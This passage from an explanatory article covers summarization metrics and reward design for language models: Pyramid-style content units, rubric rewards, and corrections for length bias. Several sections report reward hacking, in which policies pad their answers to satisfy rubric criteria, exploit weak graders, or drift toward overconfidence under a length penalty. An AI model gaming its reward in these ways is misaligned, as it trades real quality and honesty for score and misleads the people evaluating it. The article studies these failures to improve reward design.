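Smaller units seem to have made matching easier. In DUC 2005, volunteers choosing among 88 to 171 units per topic had agreement alphas between 0.49 and 0.68, though two annotators' scores for the same summaries correlated at 0.76 or more. RoSE's workers reached an alpha of 0.75. Liu and colleagues report 0.66 for REALSumm, which also used short units, and 0.49 for crowd workers' ratings in SummEval. These figures come from different tasks and summaries, so unit size is probably not the only reason agreement differed.

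With one reference per article, RoSE has no weights. Its basic score is the share of the reference's units that a summary contains, which again makes extra text free. Liu and colleagues therefore added a length penalty:

normalized score = share of units matched × e^(min(0, (1 − summary length ÷ reference length) ÷ α))

A summary no longer than its reference loses nothing. With α at 2, for example, a summary that is 50 per cent longer keeps 78 per cent of its score. The researchers set α so that the normalized scores no longer correlated with length. The effect on CNN/Daily Mail is large:

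| System | Average words | Units matched (%) | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.5 | 34.9 |
| BRIO | 69.6 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| BART | 71.0 | 38.8 | 32.3 |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.4 | 34.1 |

With the length correction, GSum's lead over GLOBAL shrinks from eight points to less than one. Like the ROUGE corrections that use a target length, this correction assumes that the reference has the right length.

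Better agreement doesn't improve the references. GPT-3's summaries contained only 27 per cent of the reference units, compared with 43 per cent for BRIO's, but RoSE's workers rated GPT-3's higher whether or not they saw the article. Careful matching can measure precisely how much of a reference a summary contains, even when readers don't want that content.

### Units written by models

The human work can be automated in two stages. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) keeps human-written units but uses an entailment model to check whether a summary contains each one. Lite3Pyramid, a version of the method, also extracts the units from the references automatically. Full automation loses much of the advantage over counting words. On RoSE's CNN/Daily Mail data, Lite3Pyramid's system-level tau with the human unit scores was 0.85, compared with 0.79 for ROUGE-1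 and 0.88 for ROUGE-L. For individual summaries, its tau was 0.45, slightly below ROUGE-1's 0.47.

Other methods don't use references. NIST had tried this for long answers to questions in its TREC evaluations. *Lessons Learned from Large Scale Evaluation of Systems that Produce Text* (McKeown, 2006) describes how judges pooled the systems' own answers and marked the facts in them as "vital" or merely "OK". Nenkova and colleagues objected that this division was subjective, and that a fact's appearance in machine output was no evidence that it mattered.

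*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) uses machine output to weight content units. Nine language models summarize an article, GPT-4o mini splits the summaries into units, and a clustering program groups units with similar meanings. A unit's weight is the size of its group. A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the square root of its length, and the resulting ranking helps train a small summarizer.

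Weighting by agreement comes from the Pyramid, but the agreement is now among models, so a mistake that several of them make gains weight. Greater length can also still raise the score. A 50-token summary with a total of 20 scores 2.83, while a 100-token summary with a total of 30 scores 3.00, even though its second half added only half as much as its first. The trained summarizer scored 44.8 on ROUGE-1 against human-written references, compared with 43.8 when a language model ranked the summaries directly. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the direct method.

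Fact-checking reverses the comparison by taking the units from the output. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), as described in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), splits a text into atomic facts and reports the share that a reliable knowledge source supports. With the article as the source, the same procedure would measure a summary's faithfulness. Unlike the Pyramid's modified score, which rises when a summary adds important facts, FActScore rises when a text leaves out doubtful ones, so on its own it would favour a summary that made one safe claim.

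Some later methods therefore combine precision and recall. According to Ryu and colleagues, Jhaveri and colleagues used a claim-based F1 score in 2025 to train a model that writes clinical notes. Precision was the share of the note's claims that the source dialogue supported, and recall was the share of the dialogue's claims that the note included.

### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, developers have used a similar procedure to train models on open-ended questions in areas such as medicine and science. A rubric is a list of criteria for answering one prompt, each with a weight. One criterion might require a statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and another might require advice to see a doctor. A language model grades the answer against each criterion, and

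reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

If a criterion describes something undesirable, the answer gets the weight by avoiding it. Rubrics keep the Pyramid's weighted list and yes-or-no questions. They also keep the modified score's fixed denominator, so unlisted content does not lower the score. Unlike in the Pyramid, the criteria can cover safety and style as well as content, and the weights no longer reflect how many people mentioned something.

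Language models also write many of the rubrics, including those in RubricHub, a large collection used in several of these experiments. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a model to write them. The reward is 1 if a rubric's scores rank two answers as a person did, and -1 if they don't. The shortest successful rubric gets 1.1 instead, provided the successful ones average at least five criteria. The bonus discourages needlessly long rubrics, but the method validates each rubric against human preferences, which have their own faults.

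In 2025, Viswanathan and colleagues published *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. Ryu and colleagues got a very different result on medical questions. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers against the rubrics and, in a separate test without a rubric, compared them with the untrained model's answers. In the table, precision is the share of an answer's statements that were necessary and correct.

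| Reward | Rubric criteria met (weighted) | Precision | Win rate over the untrained model | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| One overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |

The rubric reward worked as designed, but the answers became almost four times as long and lost nearly every comparison. Adding criteria for necessity and factual correctness hardly helped, because they were only two items on a long list.

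The overall preference had an advantage in this test because it gave an answer 1 point for beating the untrained model's answer, which is almost exactly what the win rate measures. Its grader was also told to consider the rubric. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary reward model beats a rubric. The rubric reward did less damage on science questions, where the win rate was 38.6 per cent and answers were 4,453 characters long.

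### Why the answers grew

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause in the rubrics by having a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 RubricHub prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, where the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. They explain that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way in which it could be bloated, misleading or false.

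Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a strong grader, gpt-oss-120b. Answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, length had a correlation of 0.525 with meeting presence criteria and −0.005 with meeting the others. They stress that these correlations don't prove that the rubrics caused the growth.

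Three leading models then judged the answers. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 and factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00.

Part of the fall in factual correctness comes from how the judges counted. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but they also made more claims overall, and each claim was no more likely to be false. The instructions gave 5 points for one or two false claims and 1 point for five or more, whatever the length of the answer, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same error rate. That is defensible for medical advice, since each false claim can do harm, but it means the judges were partly penalizing length.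 Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their win rates. They also tried another set, but not on the ordinary rubric reward. Neither team had people choose between the answers.

A weak grader adds a second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly credited to the policy were rejected by all three leading models. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share on medical questions rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. RoSE kept its units atomic to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

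Ryu and colleagues' remedy, FORK, adds the precision that the rubric reward leaves out. A language model splits the answer into statements of about a sentence each. For each criterion, FORK divides one point of credit equally among the statements that address it, so four statements making the same point get a quarter each. A statement counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the ordinary rubric reward.

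With precision and recall weighted equally, the policy won 68.0 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters. It met 32.5 per cent of the criteria, slightly fewer than under the ordinary rubric reward, but giving recall a little more weight brought that back up to 35.8 per cent. Replacing the harmonic mean with a simple average let the policy make up for poor recall with high precision, and it then met only 26.2 per cent.

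Length may be a symptom as much as a cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that one variant gave answers that were 42 per cent shorter but no more appropriate, and calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". A KL penalty restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning. A model trained to imitate the answers released with RubricHub scored 66.3 for appropriateness, against 54.1 for the untrained model. The paper therefore attributes the problem to the way the reward adds up separate criteria, rather than to the data.

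### What a list of statements leaves out

Adding up separate judgments ignores how the statements fit together. Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledged this drawback in 2004, since their scores ignore the order of units and their dependence on one another. In the Lockerbie example, the date of the indictment means little unless the summary also reports the indictment, but each unit's weight is counted separately. A summary with its sentences shuffled would get the same score as the original. The Pyramid's developers assumed that someone would grade linguistic quality separately, as NIST's assessors did. A policy needs a single reward, so a separate grade affects training only if it is built into that reward.

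Scoring by content units also ignores emphasis. A summary that gives the airport's closure one clause and the diverted flights three sentences scores the same as one that does the reverse, if both contain the same units. The Pyramid's weights reflect what people consider important enough to include, but not how much space or prominence they give it.

True statements can mislead in combination. Suppose an article reports that a storm stranded 400 passengers and, in a paragraph about an unrelated pay dispute, that the airport's director resigned. A summary that reads "The storm stranded 400 passengers. The airport's director resigned" suggests that the director resigned because of the storm. A fact-checker that checks each statement separately would pass both.

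Splitting a text can even remove evidence of an error. FORK's first step replaces pronouns with the names they refer to and discards transitional phrases, so that each statement makes sense alone. If the summary had joined its two sentences with "as a result", this step might drop the words that made it false, depending on whether the model treats the phrase as a transition or as part of the claim.

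Under implicit aggregation, a grader reads the whole answer with all the criteria in view and gives one score, instead of marking each criterion and adding up the results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this worked much better than the additive reward in medicine and dialogue. It helped little in science, where the criteria required substantial derivations and the list was too long for the grader to handle well. Grouping related criteria into a structured protocol worked better there. With answers limited to the same length, policies trained this way beat the additive version in 79 per cent of the blind comparisons that produced a winner in science, and 83 per cent in medicine.

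## Correcting one bias at a time

Most corrections to a reward target a single fault. For instance, a length penalty discourages wordiness, and adversarial training can stop a faithfulness metric from relying on copying. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that researchers using such methods have to identify each bias and design a fix for it. Removing one fault should improve the reward, but training still favours whatever raises the score, which may now be a different fault.

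### Spurious features and partly useful ones

A spurious feature predicts quality in the test data without contributing to that quality. For example, if the more accurate summarizers in a test also sound more certain, a confident tone will predict accuracy, even though adding "certainly" to a sentence doesn't make it more accurate.

Length is harder to classify because an extra sentence may add a useful fact or only padding. A correction that removes all credit for length penalizes both. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that tried two such corrections on reward models: balancing the training data, and splitting the reward into a quality part and a length part. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

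Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious, relative to a list of features and a dataset, if average true quality doesn't vary with it when the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed. Preference data can't fully determine which features are spurious, because many different rewards explain the same choices.

### Subtracting a feature from a reward

The simplest correction starts with a regression on a set of answers, which I'll call the checking data:

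reward = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

corrected reward = reward − g₁ × length

Suppose g₁ is 0.02 per word. A 150-word answer with a reward of 5.0 drops to 2.0, and a 100-word answer with a reward of 4.5 drops to 2.5, so the shorter answer now has the higher reward. If the researchers repeat the regression on the same data with the corrected rewards, the coefficient for length is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. That result follows from the arithmetic and would appear even if the correction were a mistake.

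The trained policy's answers are a different set of texts. Under a KL penalty with strength β, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

probability under the starting policy × e^(reward ÷ β)

Features that occur together in the starting policy's answers tend to change together during training. If the policy's shorter answers are also more confident, a correction that favours short answers will make the policy more confident, even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

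Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any untargeted spurious feature changed. In a success, quality rose and no untargeted spurious feature changed. In a "contaminated" success, quality rose but an untargeted spurious feature also changed. In substitution, an untargeted spurious feature changed and quality did not rise. In overcorrection, quality fell and no untargeted spurious feature changed. A correction can also leave both quality and the untargeted spurious features unchanged.

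### Why the checking data cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the checking data alone can always tell these outcomes apart. Their proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which we can call length, confidence and true quality. The correction removes length. Only the starting policy differs between cases, while the reward, correction and checking data stay the same. With β set to 1, confidence and quality each change by minus their correlation with length in the starting policy's answers.

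| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Every row has the same accuracy on the checking data, and any other score computed from those data is also the same. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the checking data would not help tell the outcomes apart, because they differ only in what the trained policies write.

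The substitution row is odd because confidence falls. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even a welcome one. If the sign of the correlation were reversed, confidence would rise and the proof would work equally well.

The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal policy for the given reward and KL penalty, that rewards and features are bounded, and that each listed feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Most importantly, it assumes that the checking data don't come from the starting policy. If they did, and β were known, researchers could reweight the answers to estimate what the trained policy would write, though this works poorly when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces. The proof uses normal distributions only to simplify the calculation.

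The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy correlated with results at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Scores on fixed data are therefore useful evidence, but they can't prove that a correction works.

A second theorem states that measuring quality and the other spurious features on both policies' outputs is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The developer still has to measure true quality and list the right features, which is the hard part.

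A correction can also shrink the gaps between scores, which rankings don't show. If the gaps are halved, the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward, and a developer could mistake the effect of weaker training for a successful correction.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general instructions. They scored responses with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

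They then gave the policies multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and questions from TriviaQA, which require the policies to produce the answers themselves. On TriviaQA, the policies also stated the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
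| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (chance is 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU scores showed no harm. But with the larger penalty, the model answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly while stating higher confidence in its answers. Neither change occurred when the model was trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused them. The last row measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which did not change significantly with the penalty.

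Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. Their explanation is that hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" add words, and reward models tend to score answers higher without them. A length penalty further increases the policy's incentive to drop them.

The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 with the larger penalty. Of those 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the trained policy earned more reward by sounding confident, or whether it refused more questions. The result also varied between runs, and the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty was 29 to 52 per cent. Apart from the fall in length, most changes under the smaller penalty were too small to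 be statistically reliable.

There was also little length bias to correct. The reward model's developers had already trained it on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, and without a penalty the policy's answers grew by only 6 per cent. A strong penalty might do harm here simply because it is too strong. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can reduce accuracy unnoticed, but not how often this happens.

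A policy could have exploited other features besides confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit that tested the same reward model for 17 suspected preferences by rewriting answers without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 features that a leading language model judged to be faults, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

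### Published corrections under a new test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best one before and after correction.

A calibration method published by Huang and colleagues in 2025 fits a curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction from the reward. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation was now usually negative.

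A length correction fitted across all answers can be wrong for answers to the same prompt, just as system-level agreement can differ from summary-level agreement. Suppose reward rises by 1 point per 100 words among answers to the same prompt, but by 3 points across all answers, partly because some prompts get answers that are both long and good. Subtracting 3 points per 100 words removes the overall trend but leaves a bias of 2 points per 100 words against longer answers within each prompt.

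The calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models, raised it for two and made no clear difference for the fifth. All these changes were under 2 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the calibration lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The researchers used a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model, so the method might do better with tuning.

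The other correction did better. It raised the win rate for four of the five reward models, but the fifth model's win rate fell to 46.2 per cent, where 50 would mean no change. Three of the researchers had helped develop this correction, so their comparison of the two is less independent.

Their survey of 30 papers on correcting preference-based rewards found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two where it fell only in the retest. Another 12 reported better results from trained policies or selected answers but did not track the necessary set of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction affected the quality of a policy's outputs. None of the papers measured the trained policy's confidence. This doesn't mean the corrections failed, since the papers predate this standard, and a developer may reasonably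 welcome a "contaminated" success if quality really has improved.

### Old biases and overcorrections in current reward models

The correction that performed better in the retest comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which looked for biases in the same five reward models. To test for length bias, the researchers used correct answers to GSM8K problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect answers, averaging 184. They had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it has been expanded.

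An older reward model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones preferred it more often when it was short, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The reward models also penalized hedging. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. This supports part of the explanation for the TriviaQA result, though the two papers share several authors.

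The correction of Fein and colleagues works inside the reward model, on the list of numbers h that it computes just before producing a score. They average h over answers with a feature and over answers without it, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. Then they remove that direction:

corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and α sets how much of it to remove. At α = 1, the correction reduced bias from length, hedging and, in some models, answer position. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, and the largest drop was from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

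In another test, they appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it got right. A higher correlation is better:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

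The best correction strength varied by model, and too strong a correction removed useful information along with the bias. A developer who tried only α = 1 would have concluded that the method helped the first model and harmed the other two.

Sycophancy was harder to correct this way. On questions they could answer, the reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues tested their corrections on fixed answers and with best-of-N, but did not train policies on the corrected rewards.

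### Watching for the bias during training

*MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax, 2025) describes training a large policy with corrected rewards. MiniMax used language models as judges for tasks such as creative writing and found that they scored longer answers higher regardless of the quality of the reasoning. To correct this, it gave the judges training data with more varied lengths, added examples designed to fool them and changed their architecture. It made and checked these fixes before training the policy, but they "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training".

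MiniMax then began monitoring the policy as it trained. If answers grew longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, the company immediately recalibrated the judge. It also limited the effect of extreme reward values. The report is evidence that a developer found the offline checks inadequate, but it gives no figures to show how well monitoring works. A monitor for length would miss a policy whose answers stayed short but became overconfident.

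### How to validate a correction

These results support testing a correction by training a policy with it and checking what the policy writes. For example, a developer who adds a length penalty to a summarizer's reward should train one policy with the penalty and one without, from the same starting model, and compare their summaries of the same articles. Best-of-N takes less compute and can serve as a first test, but Malik and colleagues found that a reward can do well there and training on it can still produce a poor policy.

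The comparison should cover several features besides the targeted one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For a summarizer, it should also include density and refusals, since Pham and colleagues' penalty on copying produced a model that declined to answer most questions. No list can be complete, so a good result only shows that the correction did not replace the targeted bias with another among the features measured.

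Measuring quality requires a method that doesn't share the reward's faults, such as having people check a sample of summaries against the articles. A judge that follows the same instructions as the reward may repeat the reward's mistakes, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges the rubric.

If quality falls, repeating the test with half or a quarter of the penalty helps show why. If quality improves at a lower strength, the original penalty was too strong. If every strength makes the summaries worse, the penalty is probably removing something useful. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with a starting policy from a different model family, because they prove that the same correction can help one policy and harm another.

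Another approach is to average several reward models rather than correct specific biases. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* reports that averaging reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often share systematic errors. The same checks are therefore still needed.

### What summarization researchers already did

Summarization researchers had practised much of this for years. NIST graded language and content separately, so good grammar could not make up for poor content. Stiennon and colleagues had people judge their trained policies' summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and also measured length and copying. Roit and colleagues similarly checked a specific remedy, the entailment reward. They read individual cases and found that the policy had been dropping details, although a faithfulness score alone would have shown only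 an improvement.

Researchers were less consistent about testing corrections to the scores themselves. Sun and colleagues tested their length-normalized ROUGE on summaries from existing systems, as did Durmus and colleagues with their density-resistant metric. That was reasonable for metrics meant to compare finished systems, but such tests don't show what a policy trained on the metrics would write. Kryściński and colleagues did train a policy with a reward for new phrases and had people judge readability and relevance, but they did not check faithfulness, which new wording was most likely to damage.

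Unwarranted certainty also received little attention in these evaluations. Qualifications such as "in some patients" make a summary longer, so a length penalty could encourage a policy to leave them out. The resulting summary might contain no invented facts and still claim more than its source. Researchers could test for this by using Peters and Chin-Yee's count of overly broad conclusions to compare summaries from policies trained with and without the penalty.
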